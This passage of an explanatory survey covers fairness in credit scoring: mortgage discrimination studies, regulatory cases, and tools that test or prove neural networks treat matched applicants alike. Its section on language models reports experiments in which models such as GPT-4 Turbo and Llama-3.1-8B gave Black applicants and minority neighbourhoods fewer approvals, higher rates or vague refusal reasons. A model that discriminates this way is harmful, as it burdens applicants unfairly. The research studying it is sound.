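Someone who saw only the size of the gap could not tell whether the postcode or the difference in incomes had caused it, but someone who could run the model could find out by changing the postcode on each application. If the model uses the postcode, this change reverses the decision for everyone who earns $55,000; otherwise, all decisions stay the same.

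A lender would still have to decide whether it is fair to use the postcode. If people in the north default less often at the same income, the bonus makes the model more accurate but still burdens group B.

### Rates and refusals in American mortgages

Real lenders' refusal rates differ far less by race once researchers account for applicants' finances. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, used confidential records that include details missing from the public data. Minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to the value of the home, and automated underwriting systems that do not receive race approved them less often. These observable risks explained most of the difference in refusals, leaving a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers found evidence that risks they could not observe directly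 explained at least part of the rest, and they conclude that unequal treatment has mattered less in recent years than earlier research suggested.

Even when a lender approves two people, it can charge one of them more. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, compared the interest rates paid by borrowers of equal risk. Their method relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them against default. They charge for this guarantee according to published measures of risk. A lender that sells them a loan has passed on the risk of default, so that risk gives it no reason to charge two borrowers in the same risk category different rates.

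In a 2019 version of the paper, Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Latino and Black borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more in interest on purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, 7.9 basis points is about $237 a year. In the published version, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), they estimate the total cost at more than $450 million a year.

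Bartlett and colleagues then looked separately at fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms. These lenders' rate gaps were similar to those of other lenders for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guaranteed, and smaller for some kinds of FHA loan. The 2019 version of the paper was more favorable to algorithms, reporting less price discrimination among fintech lenders and no discrimination in their loan approvals.

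Replacing face-to-face meetings with an algorithm therefore did not reliably remove the difference in price. Loan officers' prejudice cannot be the whole explanation, but the study does not identify which feature of the pricing systems was responsible. An algorithm could produce this gap without information about race, for example by charging more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

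*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reaches different results on cost. It compares minority borrowers with otherwise identical white borrowers and finds gaps in access to loans, even among applicants with the same bank and loan officer, but almost none in cost. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access and slightly larger gaps in cost. Both studies give some reason to monitor loan costs as well as approvals when lenders automate.

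### When a better model widens the gap

A more accurate model can raise one group's average loan price without using race or any proxy for it. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on American mortgages with traditional models and with machine learning. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. They report that the switch would probably increase approvals in every group but could raise average prices for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

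A numerical example illustrates one mechanism that Fuster and colleagues describe. Let x be a measure of past borrowing with an average of zero, and suppose the true risk of default, in per cent, is 2 + x². People who have borrowed either very little or a great deal are then riskier than average. Groups A and B are the same size. Half of group A has x = −1 and half has x = 1, so everyone in it has a risk of 3 per cent. Group B is split evenly between x = −3 and x = 3, so everyone in it has a risk of 11 per cent.

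The best straight-line fit to this curve is flat and gives everybody a risk of 7 per cent. A model that can fit the curve gives group A a risk of 3 per cent and group B 11 per cent, so a lender that prices by risk will cut rates for A and raise them for B. The two groups have the same average x and differ only in the spread of their values.

The flexible model is correct about each of these applicants, so individual fairness gives no reason to object to it. Someone who cares about group fairness may object because the lender has moved a cost from one group to another. A more flexible model can also combine other inputs to infer a trait that the lender left out, which Fuster and colleagues call triangulation. A lender that wants to correct the gap needs to know which of the two mechanisms produced it.

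### Credit records that predict less well

Better models do not help much if the data contain too little information about some applicants. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit records of 50 million anonymous Americans to property records and marketing data. They inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and identified lower-income applicants from the credit bureau's income estimates. They measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default.

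A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore looked at applicants' other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, and counted an applicant as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on one of these within two years of applying for a mortgage.

The main measure is the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repays above a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

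Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model caused the weakness. They trained a logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 variables from credit reports. These models predicted about as well as the commercial score and had the same weakness. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference, nor did giving the smaller group more weight in training.

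Differences in credit files explained about half of the gap. The AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. They were also more likely to have a past default on file, which makes later defaults harder to predict. Blattner and Nelson attribute some of the rest to first defaults being harder to predict for some people, for instance because their incomes are less stable.

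They estimate that making credit scores equally precise across groups would remove up to half of the gap in mortgage approvals. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had wrongly refused. The problem can also reinforce itself, since someone who cannot get a loan now will have less credit history when they next apply.

This study is good evidence that we should not expect too much from proofs about a network. Even if a verifier proved that a model treats every matched pair alike, the model could still be worse at telling reliable borrowers from unreliable ones in one group than in another. Finding that fault requires repayment records. The result also limits how much of the inequality we can blame on flexible algorithms, although the machine-learning models predicted minority and low-income status from credit reports better than the logistic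 regression did.

### Why lending data rarely identify the cause

Researchers can use records like these to show that outcomes are unequal and to estimate how much inequality remains between people with similar finances. They usually cannot tell whether a lender's network, its training data or the applicants' circumstances caused the inequality. Bartlett and colleagues, for instance, could see the rates fintech lenders charged but could not run the lenders' models on altered applications.

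Controlling for credit scores can hide the effects of past discrimination. Two applicants with the same score may get the same offer, which suggests that the lender treats them alike, even if discrimination had lowered one applicant's score. Leaving the score out makes real differences in risk look like discrimination. The right comparison depends on whether the question is about the lender or the credit system as a whole.

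### The Apple Card

A regulator can ask for records that researchers lack. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs had offered him an Apple Card credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed the bank's algorithm. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar experience, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation.

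The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which compares outcomes while holding other recorded factors constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department also found no policy of judging women by a different standard, and the bank could explain its decision for each person who had complained to the department.

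Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records. Only one might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several credit cards and the other a single card. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. An applicant who could not get an explanation could not tell whether the cause was a thin credit file or discrimination.

This is much better evidence than a few complaints, but the report omits approval rates by sex and the regression results, so outsiders cannot judge how small a difference the regression could have detected. The report also does not identify the type of model. The finding concerns people with equivalent credit records, and the department warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate the effects of past discrimination.

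As an experiment, Goldman Sachs also offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second assessment based on their purchases of Apple devices and their payment methods. The bank ended the programme after concluding that the data did not make its decisions more accurate, and the department found no violations. Purchases of expensive devices could easily be a proxy for income or neighbourhood, so a lender that used them would need to test for this.

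### Earnest

The Massachusetts case against Earnest, a student loan company, directly concerned a proxy. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, reports that Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in July 2025. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court ruled on them. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, from the law firm Frost Brown Todd, described the settlement as an example of state action at a time when federal enforcement had declined.

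Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans took into account the average default rate among former students of the applicant's college, according to the settlement document, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The state alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, in both approvals and loan terms. A matched-pair check on race could have found nothing wrong, because the effect came through the college's default rate.

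The state's announcement refers to artificial intelligence, but the refinancing model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. Anyone at Earnest could have seen from the scorecard that the college's default rate lowered the score, but not how many applicants of each race this affected. The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for unequal effects, a test that depends more on applicant data than on a verifier.

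The state also alleged that underwriters' judgment had influenced a later model. Until 2018, underwriters could override the model's recommendations without a written policy, and applicants in similar circumstances sometimes got different results. Earnest then allegedly designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can also reproduce the inconsistencies in those decisions.

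According to the document, Earnest also automatically refused applicants without at least a green card, the US permanent residence permit, until June 2023. This rule did not use a learned model, and an engineer could have found it by reading the code. Under the settlement, Earnest must test its underwriting models every year and after certain events, such as a model update.

### Language models as loan assessors

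Some lenders now use language models in the process around a loan decision. Better.com, an online mortgage lender, has connected ChatGPT to its own underwriting program, as National Mortgage Professional reports in *Better.com Launches Conversational Mortgage Credit Engine In ChatGPT*. Loan officers can ask ChatGPT for a decision, and the underwriting program applies the lender's guidelines and prices.

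Language models can also affect an application before anyone makes a credit decision. DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) tested general-purpose models in June on tasks such as matching an applicant's payroll deposits to the employer's records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave exactly the right answer 77.1 per cent of the time, though stronger models have come out since. The Close reports that in a separate experiment, applicants' names changed models' answers about which deposits might have come from abroad (*New Mortgage AI Test Finds Errors, Raising Questions for Agents and Lenders*).

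Experiments with language models avoid the main weakness of lending data because a researcher can change one fact in an application and keep the rest the same. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

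The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The 6,000 versions form 3,000 matched pairs, so at least 255 pairs were discriminatory. The model also suggested an interest rate 35 basis points higher for Black applicants. For applicants with a credit score of 654, the gaps grew to 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points. On an average loan of $334,000, a 47-basis-point increase would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

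Bowen and colleagues also express the approval gap in credit-score points, but inconsistently, giving about 120 points in their main results and 52 in the introduction. They found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Gaps also appeared when they replaced the stated race with a name or city that suggested it.

Real Black and white borrowers in a related dataset fell behind on their payments at similar rates, so the higher interest rates that the models suggested for Black borrowers were hard to justify by risk. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed the racial gap in its approvals and cut the gap in interest rates to 14 basis points.

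Agarwal and colleagues published a follow-up in November 2026 that tests neighbourhood as a proxy for race. They took 8,373 real applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and made a second version of each. They changed only the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income, replacing them with the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The new relative income had to be within 10 per cent of the original.

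Three of the four language models refused the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of the originals and 34.0 per cent of the altered versions. The applications did not mention race, so a check that changed the applicant's race would have missed this gap.

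Instructions against bias were unreliable here. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but the same instruction raised the gap for Qwen2.5-7B from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fair lending examiner raised its gap to 14.1. These results may differ from those for GPT-4 Turbo because of the models, the wording, or whether race was stated or implied, and the two studies do not separate these explanations.

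These gaps would probably differ in size in actual lending. Real lenders had refused every application in the sample, and Bowen and colleagues found larger disparities for riskier loans. The prompts contained no credit scores, which may have led the models to rely more on the neighbourhood. All four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat format that developers had trained most of them to use. No human reviewed the answers. The experiment does show that these models responded to the neighbourhood, because nothing else in the application changed.

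Agarwal and colleagues also asked for the reasons behind each refusal. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, so a lender comparing only the decisions would have found little wrong. But when it refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 per cent of the originals and 7.7 per cent of the altered versions. An applicant who receives that reason does not know what to correct before applying again.

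## Tests and proofs of equal treatment in credit models

Researchers also check ordinary neural networks for unfairness by changing one fact in an application and comparing the decisions. These networks are small enough that a program can make the comparison thousands of times, and can sometimes prove that no change of sex, race or age alters a decision. Most of the research uses the same three public datasets.

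| Dataset | Records | Attributes | What the network predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | Whether a borrower is a good credit risk |
| Adult Census | 32,561 | 13 | Whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year |
| Bank Marketing | 45,000 | 16 | Whether a client of a Portuguese bank will take out a term deposit |

Only German Credit concerns lending. It has been public since 1994, and the Adult Census records are also from 1994. By comparison, American lenders reported about ten million mortgage applications in 2023, and Blattner and Nelson's models used up to 219 variables.

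German Credit is also a poor test of a model's accuracy. Seven hundred of its 1,000 borrowers are good risks, so a model that approved everyone would be right 70 per cent of the time. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) collected five networks trained on this dataset, with accuracies from 69 to 75 per cent. The dataset also has no separate entry for sex. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) mentions that one attribute combines sex with marital status, with values such as "male, single" and "female, divorced/separated/married". A program that changes this entry from male to female may therefore change marital status too.

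### Searching for discriminatory pairs

Themis, a tool from 2017, draws people at random, changes a protected attribute and counts how often the model's answer changes. This estimates how common unequal treatment is, but random draws seldom find cases that exist only in a small region of the input space. ADF, from 2020, uses the network's gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do, to move records to places where changing sex or age is likely to flip the answer. It then searches around the cases it has found. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, point out that such a search can get stuck where the gradient is close to zero.

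Their own tool, PyFair, works without the slope. It runs the network on one record and notes the condition under which each neuron fired or stayed at zero. It then reverses one of these conditions and uses a solver to search for a record that meets the new list. A solver is a program that looks for values satisfying a list of constraints. In their small example, the first input is protected, and the record (0, 5) gets the answer 0. The solver finds that changing the first input to 6 switches the answer to 1.

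PyFair searches all possible records instead of starting from one. It joins two copies of the network that share every input except the protected ones, then looks for a discriminatory pair, meaning two records that differ only in those inputs but get different decisions. If it works through every possible combination of neuron states and finds no such pair, it has proved the network fair. There are usually far too many combinations to check, and Huang and colleagues ran into this limit even on networks they had built to be fair. PyFair did better as a search tool. It found discriminatory pairs in networks that other researchers had already retrained with ADF and a related method to remove them.

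### What a cluster adds to a pair

A lender cannot see from a long list of discriminatory pairs which ones matter most. If the cut-off is 0.5, two applicants who score 0.49 and 0.51 form such a pair, and so do two who score 0.05 and 0.95. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, therefore measure how far one person's score can move. They try every combination of the protected attributes while holding the others fixed, and count the different outcomes. Scores run from 0 to 1 and count as different if they fall into different bands of width 0.05, so the largest possible count is 20.

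Proving that no record exceeds a count of k would take k + 1 copies of the network, which soon becomes too much for a solver. The HyFair program instead uses a solver to find a first pair, then searches at random for records with higher counts. When the search fails to improve on the best count, the solver supplies a new starting point. HyFair also occasionally accepts a step to a lower count to avoid getting stuck.

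One of their income networks had 90 settings of the protected attributes. In four hours, the search found an average of 2,245 records whose score depended on those attributes. On average, only 3.8 of these records reached the highest count found, 19. For those records, the same job, education and working hours could lead to almost any score, so a developer with limited time would do well to start with them.

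Akash and colleagues then tried two repairs. The first added rules that block the regions with the highest counts, so that somebody else has to decide those cases. On the same network, this cut the number of affected records by more than half. The second repair, retraining the network on the examples found, was less reliable. On another income network, it raised the number from about 2,070 to 3,090 and the highest count from 17 to 20. A developer who retrains a network this way has to search it again.

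### Fairify, step by step

Biswas and Rajan built their program, also called Fairify, to prove that an already trained network has no discriminatory pair. It works in three steps.

1. It splits the input space. Fairify cuts the range of each attribute into pieces and treats every combination of pieces as a separate problem. For the income networks this gives 16,000 parts. One of them contains people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week.
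2. It prunes the network. Inputs vary little within one part, so many neurons can never fire there. Fairify finds them with interval bounds and asks a solver about the neurons that the bounds leave open. Removing a neuron whose output is always zero changes no answer in that part.
3. It asks the solver for a discriminatory pair. The solver receives two copies of the pruned network and looks for two people in that part who differ only in the protected attribute, with a positive output for one and a negative output for the other.

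A pair in any part makes the whole network unfair, so to prove fairness the solver must rule out pairs in every part. If the solver has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify removes more neurons, choosing ones that were inactive on 1,000 random inputs. These neurons might still activate on some other input, so any proof then holds only for the reduced network, and a lender would have to install that version to rely on it.

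Fairify's success depended on pruning. The same solver settled only one of the 25 whole networks within 30 hours, and splitting the input space did not help by itself. With all three steps, Fairify settled 19 networks in 30 minutes each. Biswas and Rajan then split the input space into smaller parts for the other six, allowed an hour for each network, and settled three more. The networks had between 10 and 318 neurons.

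| Dataset (protected attribute) | Networks | Proved fair | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing (age) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| German Credit (sex) | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Adult Census (race) | 12 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| All | 25 | 0 | 22 | 3 |

Fairify did not prove any network fair. Twenty-two of them are unfair, so more computing time would not have produced a proof. The results are weaker evidence of how well Fairify would do on a large network that is fair, because on most of the income networks it had examined fewer than one part in 500 when the first half-hour ran out.

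Akash and colleagues later used HyFair on two of the three undecided networks, both trained on Adult Census, and found records with counts of 16 or more. Only ten bands lie on each side of 0.5, so these records must include some that get opposite decisions. But HyFair let all the protected attributes vary, so the pairs may differ in attributes other than race.

Some counterexamples are odd. In one pair from Adult Census, both people are 89 and work 59 hours a week, and Biswas and Rajan report that they differ only in race. Fairify accepts any combination of values within the ranges in the training data, so this pair disproves the network's fairness just as a pair of typical applicants would. A developer can narrow the specification, for instance to salespeople who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

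Networks that receive the verdict "refuted" can also differ greatly. Two of the German Credit networks were small enough for Fairify to settle all 201 parts. It found discriminatory pairs in 195 parts for one network and in only two for the other. The second network may treat men and women alike mainly because it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Its accuracy was 70.67 per cent, hardly more than a model would get by approving everyone.

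Certificates also need checking. Akash and colleagues report that HyFair certified two Bank Marketing networks as fair, but their table lists counterexample pairs that Fairify found in both. In one network, the records in these pairs had scores in about five different bands, although the certificate allows a difference of only 0.05. HyFair's certificates and Fairify's counterexamples cannot both be right. HyFair's solver had a limit of 100 seconds, and if it reached that limit without finding a pair, the correct verdict was "undecided".

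### Scoring a network instead of passing or failing it

In *FairNNV*, Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) take 100 records from a dataset and calculate the percentage for which they can prove that a network's answer stays the same when a protected attribute changes. They call this the verified fairness score. When they changed only sex, three German Credit networks scored 74, 77 and 74 per cent, and three income networks scored between 87 and 89 per cent. Three Bank Marketing networks, with age as the protected attribute, scored between 84 and 89 per cent.

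That version of the check doesn't require a verifier, because running the network on both records gives the answer. A proof is useful when the other numerical attributes may also vary by up to a tolerance ε, because each check then covers infinitely many possible records. As ε rose from 0.02 to 0.1, the scores fell and the checks took longer, up to several minutes for some networks.

The German Credit scores are somewhat suspect. They are within three percentage points of the same networks' accuracy (74 to 76 per cent), as one would expect if the program had compared the new answer with the correct label in the data. According to the documentation, VeriVITAL's *Fairness Verification (FairNNV)*, the program compares the new answer with the network's own first answer. Zhang and Sun made that comparison on their own German Credit network and found that 87 per cent of the test records got the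 same answer when sex was changed. A sample of 100 records also leaves a margin of error of eight or nine points.

Tumlin and colleagues then looked at adversarial debiasing, a common way of making a network fairer. A second network learns to predict people's sex from the first network's output, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. On three income networks, debiasing brought the rates of favourable predictions for women and men closer together and reduced accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points. But the debiased networks generally had lower verified fairness scores than the originals.

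They suggest that debiasing works for people who resemble the training data and fails for others. A simpler possibility is that the network brings women's approval rate closer to men's by giving women a bonus, which makes more decisions depend on sex. The bonus would then improve group fairness by making individual fairness worse.

*FairQuant Certifying and Quantifying Fairness of Deep Neural Networks*, from 2025, describes a verifier that also computes a percentage, the share of individuals for whom the network's answers are provably fair. The verifier bounds the network's output over whole regions of inputs and splits any region where those bounds are inconclusive. The paper reports that the verifier is more accurate than earlier tools and several orders of magnitude faster.

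### Training a network to be fair

Zhang and Sun try to make the search unnecessary by building fairness into training. They start with a network whose weights are all close to zero, so it gives nearly everyone the same answer. Fairify proved these starting networks fair on all six datasets they used, in 2.3 minutes for German Credit and 38.1 minutes for Adult Census. During training, their program randomly replaces people's protected attributes with other values. It sets the replacement rate so that, on average, the updates do not make the network rely on the attribute.

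| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Ordinary training | Fair training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, age | 75.55 | 75.50 | 75.50 |
| German Credit, sex | 75.55 | 75.50 | 75.00 |
| Adult Census, sex | 75.4 | 83.30 | 83.23 |
| COMPAS, race | 55.6 | 72.53 | 67.75 |

Fair training lowered accuracy on German Credit by at most half a percentage point, but this is weak evidence that fairness preserves accuracy, because the untrained network was already as accurate as the trained ones. Adult Census is better evidence, since training did improve accuracy there and fair training lowered it by only 0.07 points. On the COMPAS reoffending data, fair training lowered accuracy by almost five points.

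The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Its main theorem says that a fair network is *expected* to remain fair after an update, and the proof relies on small steps and on averages over the random replacements. For a finite number of training records δ, Zhang and Sun bound the chance that an update moves a neuron's value by more than τ:

P(change > τ) ≤ σ² / (δτ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the change. More records make a large deviation less likely but do not rule it out, so the guarantee for each step is statistical. Zhang and Sun nevertheless treat the trained networks as proved fair for every input. They used Fairify on the networks before training and relied on the theorem afterwards. They found no record in the test data whose answer changed, which is encouraging but covers only those records.

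They also left out the simplest alternative, a network that never receives the protected attribute. If a network is fair for every input, its decisions do not depend on that attribute, so some rule that does not use it would make exactly the same decisions. A lender would want to know whether the special training produces a more accurate rule than simply deleting the attribute from the data.

### What a confidence threshold leaves out

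When used to test fairness, the global check by Athavale and colleagues excludes a pair of people if the network's confidence is low for both. Earlier verifiers could not handle this condition because the usual formula for confidence contains exponentials. Athavale and colleagues replace the formula with straight-line bounds and prove a limit on the resulting error. Their program can find the lowest confidence threshold at which the proof succeeds by repeating the check at different thresholds.

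Suppose the confidence threshold is 75 per cent, and a network gives a man a 70 per cent chance of being a good risk and an otherwise identical woman a 30 per cent chance. The lender approves him and refuses her. The network's confidence is 70 per cent in both answers, so the check ignores the pair. It would also ignore any other pair in which both chances lie between 25 and 75 per cent.

The exempt applicants are the borderline ones, whose decisions are the easiest to change. Global robustness needs some exemption of this kind, but strict individual fairness does not, so for two people who differ only in sex, the exemption weakens the guarantee more than is mathematically necessary.

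### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Every verifier described so far needs the network's weights, which lenders usually keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) used these proofs in FairProof, a system for fully connected networks. The lender runs a fairness check on its own computers and sends the customer the decision, a fairness certificate and a proof that it computed the certificate correctly. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

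The main obstacle has been the time it takes to produce the proofs. *FairZK* (2025) bounds the unfairness of logistic regression models and neural networks without relying on a particular dataset. It produces proofs between 3.1 and 1,789 times faster than a naive approach and an existing scheme, depending on the size of the model.

*Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem in earlier protocols. Their certificates assume exact arithmetic, but zero-knowledge proofs use rounded numbers, and they round more coarsely than ordinary software does. A network that narrowly fails the check could therefore receive a valid-looking certificate. For each value, Azkaban computes a range that is certain to contain the exact result. This prevents rounding errors from giving a failing network a certificate, though they can still deny one to a network that should pass.

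Despite this extra care, Azkaban produces proofs up to a hundred times faster than the best earlier protocol for individual fairness. It also handles much larger networks, including the convolutional networks common in image recognition, and can certify robustness.

If the first property tested turned out to be the wrong one, an outsider with the model's weights could test another. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret, so someone who holds only the proof learns only about the property that the lender agreed to prove.

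### The objection to changing one entry

These methods all change one entry in a person's record and keep the others the same, or nearly the same. Critics answer that discrimination rarely works like that. A woman's sex may have affected her pay, her choice of job and the gaps in her employment long before she applied for a loan. If a program changes her sex but keeps her income, it compares her with a man who earns the same, which does not show how the lender would have treated her if she had been a man all her life. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made this argument about race in 2019, holding that race is not a separate trait that one can switch while the rest of a life stays the same. Because such traits are tied to the rest of a person's life, other entries in the record, such as postcodes, can act as proxies for them.

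Zhang and Sun acknowledge that protected attributes correlate with other attributes in complex ways and are hard to separate from them. They still define fairness by changing only the protected attribute.

A second objection concerns the word "similar". The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2021 that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because someone has to make moral judgements before anyone can apply the mathematics. A lender has to decide, for instance, whether a person who missed three payments during an illness is similar to one who missed three for no known reason. Fleisher also argues that some values cannot be put on a common scale, and that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. The all-zero network that Zhang and Sun use in one of their proofs illustrates the last point, because it gives everyone the same result and would still treat similar people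 similarly if that result were a refusal.

Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness comes mostly from different assumptions about why groups differ. Someone who believes that women's lower incomes result from unfair pay may not accept income as a neutral measure of which applicants are similar. Using the matched-pair check means taking a side in that dispute, because the check treats every attribute except the protected one as a legitimate reason for a different decision.

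Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned in 2019 that fairness is a property of a whole social system, including the people who act on a score, and that a definition restricted to the software leaves out much of what matters. A network could pass every check described here even if loan officers override its decisions for some applicants and not others.

These objections give strong reason not to call a network fair just because it passes the matched-pair check, but much less reason to excuse a network that fails it. A lender that approves one applicant and refuses another whose record differs only in race needs a very good explanation under any theory of fairness. The 22 refutations from Fairify are therefore more informative than 22 proofs would have been, at least where the pairs describe people who could exist.

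### Three replies and what they assume

One reply is to widen the measure of similarity so that the check also covers people whose other attributes differ slightly. Fairify can treat two people as similar even if their ages differ by five years or their marital status differs. It disproved the fairness of 21 of the 25 networks under one set of wider definitions and 22 under another, within an hour per network. This catches some unfairness that exact matching misses, but somebody still has to decide which differences to ignore and how large they can be. Researchers can also learn a similarity measure from people's judgements, but Fleisher warns that it may reproduce their prejudices.

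Another reply is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group and everything that depends on the group had changed too. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $50,000 and ignores sex. A woman earns $48,000, and unequal pay has lowered her income by $5,000. If a program changes only her sex, the lender still refuses her, so the rule passes the matched-pair check. If her income also changes, to $53,000, the lender approves her, so the rule fails the counterfactual test.

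The answer depends on the $5,000, which comes from a causal model of how sex affects pay. Under a different model, in which she earns less for reasons unrelated to her sex, the lender would pass on the same data. The lender may also object that she has to repay the loan out of $48,000. Tumlin and colleagues call one of their checks "counterfactual fairness" and credit Kusner and colleagues with the definition, but they hold all the other attributes fixed. Their check is therefore the same as the matched-pair check and does not answer the objection.

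The last reply is to verify group fairness, which compares approval rates between groups and so reflects the effect of the other inputs. In 2021 Bing Sun and colleagues published a method that builds a simplified probabilistic model of a neural network, a Markov chain, and uses it to calculate rates for each group with a statistical guarantee. Other researchers have used Bayesian networks, which describe how attributes depend on one another, so that the calculation accounts for correlations such as the one between sex and income.

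Sampling is much better suited to this property than to individual fairness, because one rare pair of applicants hardly changes an average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a lender that runs its model on about 22,000 randomly drawn applicants from each of two groups can be 95 per cent confident that both measured approval rates are within one percentage point of their true values. With 500 from each group, the most a dataset the size of German Credit could supply, the margin grows to 6.6 points.

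The guarantee holds only for the population the applicants come from. If a lender starts advertising in another city, the rates may change even though the network has not. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese et al., 2025) addresses this by certifying group fairness on the applications a lender actually receives, again with zero-knowledge proofs. The certificate no longer relies on a guess about future applicants, but the lender must know which group each applicant belongs to, and someone must still choose which rates should be equal.

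## What robustness verifiers have proved

Neural network verifiers had their best-known success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to give the system's advice, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five inputs, which are the distance and direction of another aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options, which are doing nothing or turning left or right, weakly or strongly, and the system advises the option with the lowest score.

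Engineers stated ten properties that these networks should satisfy. One requires a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks.

In 2017 Katz and colleagues used their program Reluplex to prove most of the properties they tried, including the one about the strong right turn. They also found a counterexample to one property. When the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or withdraw it, but for some inputs it did neither. Reluplex took about four and a half days of computing to prove one property for 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. Ladner and colleagues put the original times at seconds to days per check, and some checks never finished.

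Three verifiers now settle all 186 checks in less than two minutes each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47. The French verifier PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 36 checks in the 2026 results. Some of this speedup comes from faster hardware.

This problem suits proof unusually well because it has only five inputs. A verifier that cuts the range of each input into ten pieces gets 100,000 small problems, which a computer can work through. The same cuts on a digit image with 784 pixels would give 10⁷⁸⁴ problems. The engineers could also state the properties they wanted in terms of distances and angles, so nobody had to choose an ε. Each property covers a range of flight situations instead of a small region around one example.

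Networks with few inputs are also easier to check with methods that don't produce proofs. SobolBox, which only samples inputs and searches near the extreme outputs, gave the right verdict on 157 of the 186 checks and no wrong verdicts. Each proof covers only one piece of advice, so proving that two aircraft stay apart would also require a model of how they move after each turn.

### The 2026 competition

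Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition, which ran them on rented computers of equal cost. The teams voted on which benchmarks to include in the main set, called the regular track. Each benchmark is a group of related checks and is worth up to 100 points, however many checks it contains. Most of the right answers aren't known in advance, so a verdict of "proved" counts as correct unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample.

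The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 checks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the checks (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when eight teams submitted verifiers and the regular track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

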